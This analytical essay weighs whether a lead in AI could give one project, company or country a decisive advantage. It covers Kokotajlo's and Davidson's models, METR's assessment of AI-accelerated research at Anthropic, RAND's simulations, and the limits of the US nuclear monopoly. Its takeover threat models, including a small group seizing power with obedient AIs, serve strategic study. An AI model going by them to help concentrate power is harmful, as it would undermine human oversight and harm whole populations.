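Kokotajlo also used a model to explain how a project would stay ahead. Each project discovers ideas and either publishes them or keeps them secret. It can use its own secrets and everything that anyone has published. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if the others together discover far more. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones, the leader's advantage in ideas keeps growing.

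In 2019 Kokotajlo took this to mean that the lead in time would probably grow too, or at least survive. He imagined the leading companies keeping their discoveries to themselves while they continued to learn from public research. Allowing for some leaks and spying, he thought the front-runner might be six months ahead, which he compared to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial age. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster than in the industrial age, six months would be worth 5 to 50 years, and the lead would reach his 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

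*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* corrects an earlier argument that confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in years. A hoard of 100 secret ideas puts the leader ten years ahead if the rival finds 10 ideas a year, but only one year ahead if the rival finds 100 a year. To stay ten years ahead at the faster rate, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas.

Kokotajlo compared two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. If one car enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Real projects share a lot. In his second example, the leader makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research, which is like a strong wind that pushes both cars and provides 90% of the leader's acceleration. The distance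 between the cars still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

Suppose the leader starts with 100 ideas and its closest rival with 70. The rival is learning 10 ideas a year, so it is three years behind. Neither learns the other's secrets, and the rival finds seven ideas for every ten the leader finds, in proportion to what they knew at the start. The leader then gains 900 more ideas, by which time the rival is learning 100 a year.

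| Share of its new ideas that the leader finds itself | Final lead in ideas | Final lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 3 years |
| 30% | 111 | 13 months |
| 10% | 57 | 7 months |

The leader's advantage starts at 30 ideas and grows in every case. But its lead in time stays the same only if the projects share nothing, and falls by four-fifths if 90% of the leader's new ideas are public. Kokotajlo concluded that, for a project responsible for only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through the whole transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

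Like published research, cheaper computer chips would help both projects, as long as both could buy them, and so would any AI system that the leader sold to the public.

### Whether the lead in ideas is what counts

A reader of the review asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. If so, a shrinking lead in time might not matter.

Kokotajlo had in effect already assumed this. In the example above, a lead of 300 ideas is a lead of 30 years at the old speed, three years at ten times that speed, and 0.3 years at 100 times. If the time needed for dominance shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, then a lead of 300 ideas is decisive however fast progress is.

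So the reader was probably right, but the original argument still fails. In the table, the leader reaches 300 ideas only if the projects share nothing. If 90% of its new ideas come from public research, it reaches 57, which would have been less than a six-year lead in the industrial age. However, a leader whose lead falls from three years to seven months has nearly twice as large an advantage in ideas as before, but less time to use it.

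Calendar time matters if the leader has to build something. A seven-month lead is too short for a weapon that takes a year to manufacture, but it might be plenty for a cyberattack. Kokotajlo's proportional rule works only if factories, tests and military training speed up as much as research does, and he had no data to show that they would. He said it would be a great confirmation of the idea if someone found that the lead needed for dominance had shrunk in proportion as the number of new ideas per year rose.

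Another reader doubted that we can count ideas on a single scale. Projects work on different abilities, and each ability may improve in a burst while the easy discoveries last and then level off. Several projects could then be ahead at once, each in its own field. A leader might have a broad advantage in most fields or an overwhelming one in a single important field, and counting its total ideas wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Kokotajlo thought his model was compatible with ideas becoming harder to find. But if the difficulty rises fast enough, the leader slows down first and its lead in ideas shrinks too.

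### Whether leaks would speed up too

Kokotajlo's original essay had a second argument for long leads. He expected research to become 10 to 100 times faster, but leaks and successful spying to become only a little more common, because they depend on people and institutions. A spy would still need years to rise through an organization. Britain could not keep its industrial technology at home for as long as 30 years, but with faster research, 30 years of progress would take three years or less, and a company might keep a secret that long.

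If every secret leaked after exactly one year and the rival could use it at once, the leader could never be more than a year ahead. With progress ten times as fast as in the industrial age, a one-year lead would equal ten years of progress at the industrial-age pace, and with progress 100 times as fast, it would equal 100 years. But if leaks sped up as much as research did, the lead would never exceed one year of industrial-age progress, however fast research became.

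A reader of the later review made a similar point, and Kokotajlo agreed that slow leaks would make a decisive advantage more likely than it was during earlier periods of rapid progress. He was unsure whether they would offset the automatic shrinking of the lead. Slow leaks would not stop rivals from making the same discoveries independently, and faster research would help rivals make them sooner.

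Readers also disagreed about how much a thief would gain. One doubted that a slower team could learn to use the leader's code as skilfully as the leader within three years, let alone four months. Another expected that people would also get faster at understanding stolen code, partly because they could automate much of the testing. The second view looks stronger now that AI systems are good at reading and changing code.

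After correcting his mistake, Kokotajlo no longer thought that a gradual transition would tend to preserve leads. He still thought a decisive advantage was possible if progress was unevenly distributed, and guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably gain one. In the table, a leader that finds 30% of its new ideas itself ends up only 111 ideas ahead because its closest rival finds 189 of its own. If the rest of the research were spread over many small projects and the closest rival found only 27, the lead would be 273 ideas, close to the 300 mark. We therefore can't predict much from the leader's share of research without also knowing the closest rival's share.

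### What METR found at Anthropic

AI could make progress more uneven if a company used its best systems for its own research before anyone else had them. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the extent to which this was happening at Anthropic. METR could access data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing for 11 weeks, and it interviewed about 15 employees.

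METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

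METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and mostly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

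These figures depend on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica reports that different methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI is automating.

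An industry-wide change might also explain some of the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently because companies began to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, and its competitors soon had their own, so the discovery helped the whole industry. But it came a year before the acceleration METR measured, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

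### Why a tenfold speed-up may only double progress

In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a figure of about ten is still plausible. She works backwards from the doubling of overall progress.

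Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. If each contributes half of normal progress and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are equally important, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the work times the square root of the computing power. To make discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computing power, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten times as fast.

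Cotra warns that AI progress could compound very quickly inside a company, with each better model speeding up work on the next. But limited computing power might hold a leader back. She calculates that if researchers become 100 times as productive with no more computing power for experiments, discoveries come only ten times as fast. A rival with slightly worse AI and many more chips could therefore keep up.

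An AI that chose better experiments would loosen this limit. In Cotra's formula, making each experiment twice as useful would speed up discovery by about 40%. But if the leader sold that AI to the public, its rivals could use it to choose better experiments too.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself. This suggests that Anthropic still needs human researchers for some of its most valuable ideas, and those researchers can change jobs.

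### Google DeepMind's mixed evidence

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration of its AI research, according to the Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). The company had surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists. AI was writing more than 75% of its production code, but in September AI agents handled only 11.9% of changes without human work, up from 7.5% in April.

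The company's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, up from 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and half a year is a short time to detect such a change. The company's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

Six weeks later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was driving the recent leap in the company's models. Google had released more models by then, so both accounts could be accurate. But he gave no measurements, and he was explaining to the public why Google could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. The October report is better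 evidence, though it provides little information about November.

### A company that keeps its discoveries to itself

In responding to the METR study, Anthropic acted like the leading companies that Kokotajlo imagined going quiet. It removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks. So Anthropic, at least, thinks it knows something about speeding up research that its competitors would find useful.

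Anthropic also has better AI than it sells. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the largest gains came from models that the company had not released. This makes it harder for competitors to see how far ahead Anthropic is. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

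Whether faster progress lengthens Anthropic's lead depends on what its rivals are doing. If Anthropic is six months ahead and doubles its speed for a year while a rival continues at the old pace, it makes two years of ordinary progress to the rival's one and ends up 18 months ahead. If the rival accelerates in the same way six months later, the lead returns to six months, but those months contain twice as much progress as before. If both double their speed at once, perhaps because they are using the same new method, the lead falls to three months. METR examined only one company, and Google DeepMind measured its own progress in a different way, so we can't yet tell which of these cases is closest to what is happening.

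## Whether a leader could outgrow the rest of the world

A country far enough ahead in AI might come to dominate the others without attacking anyone, because its economy would grow so much faster than theirs. The researcher Tom Davidson makes this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He considers only the economics, not whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, and he describes his conclusions as tentative.

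### Growth that speeds itself up

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes, so an economy eight times as large as another will still be eight times as large a century later.

Davidson thinks this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do the mental and physical work people do. A country can already use its income to build more factories, but it can't build the people to work in them. With AGI it could build workers too. Their output would pay for still more workers, and growth would keep getting faster.

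He illustrates this with an equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output at time t, and its growth rate is always a constant, k, times its current output. The country with the larger output therefore grows faster. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 2, the follower with 1, and k is 0.01. At first the leader grows by 2% per period and the follower by 1%.

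| Period | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

The follower stays exactly 50 periods behind. It reaches an output of 2 in period 50, for example, and 10 in period 90. The gap in output widens even though the lag is constant, as with Kokotajlo's two cars on the motorway ramp.

The equation must fail before period 50, when it makes the leader's output infinite, because real growth would run into physical limits first. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of the world's production. He thinks the most advanced technology might allow it to double in weeks.

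### Trade and the need for more than half

The equation treats each country as if it grew entirely on its own. But countries that trade with each other grow together, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. If every country got AGI at the same time and all countries except the United States traded among themselves, they would form a bloc three times as large as the United States and would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

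He thinks the United States might get there through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, he says, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1 to 3 now to 8 to 3, or 73% of the total.) This comparison seems generous, because the economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that Britain's share was about 3% in 1700 and 9% in 1870, so the rise is eightfold only if measured from around 1500. Repeating Britain's rise since 1700 would give the United States only just over half of world output.

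China could also come to produce more than half of world output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half at market exchange rates, but after adjusting for differences in prices, the advanced economies produce only about 40%.

But no country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips by itself. Davidson accepts that cutting off trade would be expensive, but argues that a leader might do it anyway. If it did so suddenly and output fell by two-thirds everywhere, a leader that had produced more than half of world output would still produce more than half. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its economy grew more slowly without ever shrinking. If output were doubling every few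 weeks, the leader would soon make up the loss. Because the leader could manage without trade, other countries might agree to terms that let it keep trading and still outgrow them.

The reply assumes that the leader and the rest of the world would lose about the same share of their output. If the leader started with 60% of world output and lost two-thirds of that, while the others lost half of theirs, the two sides would have equal output, and the leader could no longer count on outgrowing the rest. A leader in AI that relied on foreign chipmaking machines might well lose a larger share than its suppliers did.

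### Why copying is the strongest objection

Davidson finds the third objection the most convincing. The leader has to discover new technologies, while everyone else can copy them, which is usually easier. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt technology that already existed. AI has followed the same pattern so far. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing power to think with. Davidson believes the graph alone made similar models much easier to build.

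A government could try to stop the copying, but it would have to bar its own companies from very profitable business. AGI would give the United States an enormous supply of mental work, but most of the factories, raw materials and manual workers it could make more productive are in other countries. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services abroad. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, and those robots would build the next generation there. Most of the new machines would end up outside the United States even if it had a big lead in AI.

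Blocking these sales would make the United States poorer in the short run, and many Americans would dislike shutting out other democracies to dominate them. Davidson thinks a government might do it anyway in two situations. A small group might seize power with the help of obedient AIs and then forbid any trade that helped others catch up. Or the United States and its allies might act together against authoritarian countries by extending their existing controls on AI chip exports. He considers the second more likely.

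Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates copying. In the discussion under the essay's copy on the forum LessWrong, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he repeats his argument that leaks would not speed up as much as research. He applies it to products too, because engineers would still take months or years to work out how a rival had made one.

Davidson replied that the engineers copying the technology would also have AI, and might use China's or even rent the leader's. A copier also starts with clues that the inventor didn't have, so Davidson saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than imitation. Kokotajlo agreed this would be true if both sides had equally good AI. But in AI 2027, a project six months behind at the height of the intelligence explosion does research roughly 100 times more slowly than the leader. Davidson conceded that Germany might then be too slow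 to keep up.

Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagree about whether other countries could then catch up. Davidson expects improvements in AI software to level off at some point, after which other countries would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories still had many years of growth ahead, those countries could catch up. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have more than half of the world's useful machinery by then. He thinks even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. He acknowledged that Israel couldn't do this if the United States had more than ten times as much computing power, because the United States would catch up too quickly.

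So the strength of the objection depends on how good the followers' AI is while the leader's economy is taking off. A country whose AI is a few weeks behind could probably copy fast enough to matter, but one with no advanced AI of its own and no access to anyone else's probably couldn't.

Even if Germany couldn't copy the technology, it could tax the American-owned factories on its territory. Kokotajlo answers that European colonizers also built railways, mines and plantations on other people's land, often through peaceful trade, and the people who lived there did not end up in charge. Davidson found the comparison chilling. But colonial governments usually had soldiers to protect those investments, so colonialism is a poor example of a country coming to dominate others through economic growth alone.

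### The danger of setting a precedent

The last objection is that a group might outgrow everyone else and later split in the same way. If 51% of the world economy left the other 49% behind, just over half of that 51% could then do the same to its partners. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first split, like the conspirators in Bostrom's example.

Davidson has several answers. People stage coups despite similar risks. Countries might use AI to make unbreakable promises to one another. Members of a bloc of democracies might trust one another not to split, because no smaller group would have an equally strong cause to unite it. And a single country's government can stop half of its economy from breaking away. He finds the last two most persuasive.

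One reader questioned whether the government would keep that power. If a few people owned the AIs and produced almost everything, the government might depend on them more than they depended on it. The owners could then choose their own partners, perhaps forming a much smaller group that could more easily keep its technology secret.

### Resources in space

A leader could also get ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson calculates that a country able to capture the rest might increase its output a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials to build the equipment.

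Expanding into space wouldn't necessarily change the balance between countries. If a country with 60% of world output took 60% of the solar system, its share would stay the same. To increase its share, it would need some advantage from being first, and its rivals would have to let it go ahead. They would have good reason to object, though Davidson suggests that the leader might reassure them with a believable promise to respect their territory. He leaves open whether the first country into space could take nearly everything.

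Space might matter more as a way to make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose growth in the earlier example stops when a country's output reaches 100, because technology can't improve any further. The leader gets there in period 49 and the follower in period 99, and from then on they are equal. But if the leader claims the solar system in period 49, when it has 98% of all output, the follower will have little left to expand into. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it provides no means of stopping a country 50 times as rich as everyone else.

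### Whether one company could do it

Davidson also thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental work, counting quality as well as quantity. But it would own very few factories, machines and buildings, and would have perhaps a few months or years to acquire them before a rival caught up.

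The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, far too much for the company to buy, so it would need machines that could make more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of them and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the rest of the world combined. If they instead doubled once a year, as Davidson estimates they would just after AGI, it would have less than $1.7 trillion after the same nine months.

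He later decided that he had measured the lead from too early a point. The company's AI would keep improving after AGI, and by the time it levelled off, it might be able to design machines that doubled much faster. He would still bet against a company outgrowing the world, but he now thinks the most plausible version involves a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and robots that double every month at first, then more quickly. Monthly doubling alone would turn that capital into only $16 trillion in six months. To pass $400 trillion, the robots would have to double every 17 days on average.

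A company has one advantage over a country, because it can refuse any sale that would help others catch up. But it would need help from businesses such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with a competitor instead. Kokotajlo thinks a company with superintelligence could get around this by hiring ASML's staff or buying from its suppliers. Davidson expects that to take many months, because much of ASML's knowledge is in people's heads or on machines with no internet connection. The government would also have strong reasons to step in, since a company with that many factories could make weapons.

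### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report RAND published in February, examines when an early lead in AGI would grow and when it would fade. Tobias Sytsma, a RAND economist, defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which the economic gap between leader and follower keeps widening until the follower can no longer contest the lead. This can happen even if the leader doesn't want to dominate anyone.

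Sytsma's model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it. He finds three ways a gap can reinforce itself. The first is an intelligence explosion. The second is what he calls a development flywheel: a country that uses AI widely learns how to improve it, and the improvements lead people to use it more. In the third, the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it run more AI and earn more. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat, because a shortage of hardware then holds back the follower more than the leader.

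The flywheel shows how a lead can grow even while the follower is copying successfully. Let x be the leader's advantage in quality and z its advantage in use, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the initial head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the model comes down to two equations (with simpler letters than Sytsma's):

dx/dt = bz − ax

dz/dt = cx − ez

Copying and investment by the follower close the gaps in quality and use at rates a and e. Wider use improves quality at rate b, and better quality widens use at rate c. The lead grows without limit if bc is greater than ae. Suppose each gap would shrink by 20% a year without this feedback, so ae is 0.04. The lead then fades if b and c are both 0.1, which makes bc 0.01, but keeps growing if both are 0.3, which makes bc 0.09.

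Because nobody knows the true values for AGI, Sytsma drew 4,000 random combinations from wide ranges and ran each for 20 simulated years. The leader had a head start of between three months and two years, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. He counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If two blocs start out equal, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades to reach that ratio.

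About 40% to 60% of the runs reached this hundredfold gap, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. In another 20% to 24% the lead faded, and in the rest it grew more slowly. Sytsma's summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to reach the gap of about 10 years through an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years by the other routes. The fastest runs took three years.

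These results depend heavily on how many runs assume an intelligence explosion, so it would be a mistake to read them as a 40% to 60% chance of dominance. One of the numbers Sytsma varied determines whether better AI speeds up its own improvement. He let it range from −0.3 to 0.5, with all values equally likely, and every positive value means an intelligence explosion. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs therefore assumed one from the start, and 1,942 of those reached the threshold. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, and that rate of about 5% is the more relevant result for anyone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen. Nearly all of the 82 got there through the hardware moat, and only two through the flywheel.

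Sytsma also tested two responses by the follower once the leader's income reached five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies needed to build more hardware. In "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have opened within the 20 years.

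| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped, especially against an intelligence explosion, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it began early enough. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response matters more than its strength, and warns that a policy that works when the gap is twofold may fail when it is fivefold. But strength also mattered, since without an intelligence explosion, strong denial was three times as successful as weak denial at the same fivefold gap. The model also assumes that each response works as intended and costs the follower nothing, though a country with a fifth of the leader's income might struggle to cut off the leader's supplies.

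Sytsma acknowledges that the model leaves out much else. It has only two blocs, so it excludes allies or neutral countries that might help the follower. It assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and stays under its owners' control. It also treats the rate of copying as fixed. If followers copied more as they fell further behind, a gap that would otherwise widen forever could instead stop growing, though it would still be very large. Sytsma offers the results as a study of how these feedbacks work rather than a forecast.

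The model measures income, not military power. In the LessWrong discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Davidson that the American economy is already about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to a country that could respond with nuclear weapons.

### A second Great Divergence

Historians use the term Great Divergence for the period when the first countries to industrialize pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper from January, examines whether AI could cause a second one. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter in the president's annual economic report from April, covers the same question.

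The first Great Divergence is only partly a precedent for what Davidson describes. It lasted well over a century and helped European countries to rule much of the world, but no single country outgrew the rest of the world. Belgium, Germany, the United States and later Japan adopted British methods fast enough to prevent any one country from dominating the others, and Britain's share of world output never got much above 9%. Industrial technology spread more slowly elsewhere, which left a huge gap between rich and poor countries.

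The council lists forecasts in which AI raises the level of output by about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years, but it doesn't answer its own question. Even the highest forecast would fall well short of what Davidson's argument requires. If American output rose by 45% and no other country gained anything, the American share of the world economy would go from 25% to about 33%.

These forecasts assume that AI can replace only some human work, and the council largely leaves AGI out of its paper. It does mention Robin Hanson's 2001 estimate that the economy could grow by 45% a year if machines could do everything people do. Output would then double in less than two years, which is about as fast as Davidson thinks one country's output would need to double for it to outgrow the rest of the world.

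The council is also an arm of a government that wants American "dominance" in AI, and its paper ends with a discussion of the administration's policies. Its strongest evidence for an American lead is on money. Private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, although the Chinese government was expected to spend another $56 billion in 2025. The lead in quality was much smaller. The council cites a November 2025 Microsoft report, which found that seven countries had models among the world's best 200 and that the last of them, Israel, was only 11 months behind the United States. American investors had spent more than ten times as much as those of any other country, but this had apparently not given American companies a lead of many years.

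Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 predictions of how much AI will add to annual growth. Most are below 3 percentage points and several are below half a point, with Acemoglu's the lowest at 0.07 points. In 2023, Goldman Sachs predicted about 1.5 points. If the United States grew 1.5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else, it would need 74 years to go from a quarter of world output to half.

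Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculate that economic growth would rise to about 18% a year if AI could do all human work within 20 years. A model from Epoch AI produces faster growth, 30% a year by 2035, though its lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect growth that fast so soon. If the United States grew by 18% a year and the rest of the world by 2%, the country would produce more than half of world output in about eight years.

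The forecasts differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how much work AI will do. Acemoglu estimates that within ten years AI will profitably take over or assist with 4.6% of tasks and cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%. Those figures make a small effect on growth almost unavoidable, but they come from studies of what AI could do in 2023 and early 2024, and it can do far more now. Korinek and Suh assume that AI will eventually do everything, which makes very fast growth almost as hard to avoid. The low forecasts are therefore good evidence that AI with limited abilities won't let one country outgrow the world. They are much weaker evidence about AGI, because almost none of them predict what it would do.

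## Whether a lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

Even a country that produced most of the world's goods couldn't safely dictate to a rival that could destroy its cities. To be decisive against Russia or China, a lead in AI would have to remove that danger. The United States faced almost no such danger from July 1945 to August 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons, yet it neither disarmed the Soviet Union nor gained control over Soviet actions.

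### The American monopoly

The American stockpile was tiny at first. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives these totals:

| 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 | 235 | 369 |

Other records give smaller numbers, such as about 50 bombs in June 1948 and 300 in June 1950. The numbers probably differ because these are mid-year counts and Gartner's are from the end of the year, when there were many more bombs.

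Most of these bombs were stored as unassembled parts. A trained team needed about two days to assemble one, but the wartime teams had returned to civilian life, and the army didn't form a new one until August 1947. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), military planners thought they needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, and President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned in 1947 how few there were. The stockpile didn't pass 400 until 1951, well after the monopoly had ended.

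The United States would also have had trouble delivering the bombs. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) calls the American atomic force in these years a paper tiger. In 1947 Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, had only 22 aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb. Some targets were so distant that crews would have had to fly one-way missions. The crews' information about targets was often out of date or wrong, and the United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union. In January 1949 the crews practised an attack on Dayton, Ohio, using maps from 1938, which were still better than their maps of Soviet cities. Two-thirds of the 303 simulated bombs missed by more than 7,000 feet (about two kilometres).

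A 1947 war plan called for 34 atomic bombs on 24 Soviet cities, and a plan from January 1949 called for 133 bombs on 70 cities. A committee of American officers concluded in May 1949 that such an attack might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet Union had won the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people. The planners expected that the Soviet army could overrun most of western Europe in about 45 days.

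### Why the monopoly brought so little control

Some Americans wanted to use force while they could. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. But two of the best-known public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the first Soviet test. Truman's administration disowned one, a speech by its navy secretary. The other came from an air force general who boasted that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week, and the air force suspended him.

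The simplest explanation for why the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union is that an attack would probably have failed. This explains the first three years or so well, but it fits the later years less well. By June 1950 the United States had more than 260 aircraft that could carry atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union had only a few bombs and hardly any way to deliver them. The United States still didn't attack in the 1950s, when, according to Pimpale's 2026 post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, it briefly had nuclear primacy, the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces without suffering unacceptable retaliation.

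American leaders must therefore have been unwilling as well as unready. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that these leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a preventive nuclear attack, and didn't want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. There is good evidence that Truman thought this way. After a briefing on a war plan in May 1948, he asked for an alternative without atomic bombs, partly because the American people might not let him use them "for aggressive purposes". Many officials also saw less reason to hurry because they thought they had years to spare.

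Nuclear threats didn't achieve much either. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that if he didn't stop stalling, Byrnes would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket and "let you have it". American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* calls this a crude attempt at atomic diplomacy. Their conference ended without agreement. Over the next few years the Soviet Union brought communist governments to power across eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin.

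Soviet forces never shot down the aircraft that supplied West Berlin, and Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may have helped deter him from going further. It was more useful for protecting what the United States and its allies already held than for making him give anything up, perhaps because he found it easier to believe that Americans would use it in defence.

### The arithmetic of a second strike

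The Soviet Union could do almost nothing to American cities in 1945. Today's nuclear powers rely on being able to retaliate after an attack, which is called a second strike, so they keep weapons where an enemy can't easily find or destroy them. The United States has missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies entirely on submarines.

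If an attack destroyed 95% of a country's 300 warheads, the remaining 15 could destroy several of the attacker's largest cities. Russia has about 1,700 long-range warheads ready for use, so destroying 95% of them would leave about 85. Winter-Levy and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani think even a 95% effective strike would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed them for 80,000 Hours.

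The chance of destroying everything is much smaller than 95%. If the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each of the 300 warheads, the results are:

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |

In reality, many warheads would survive or be lost together. A single submarine may carry as many as 200, so one that escaped could do enormous damage. Grouping also makes it more likely that an attack would destroy every warhead. If the 300 warheads were on 30 vehicles and the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each vehicle, an average of 15 warheads would still survive, but the chance that none survived would rise to 21%.

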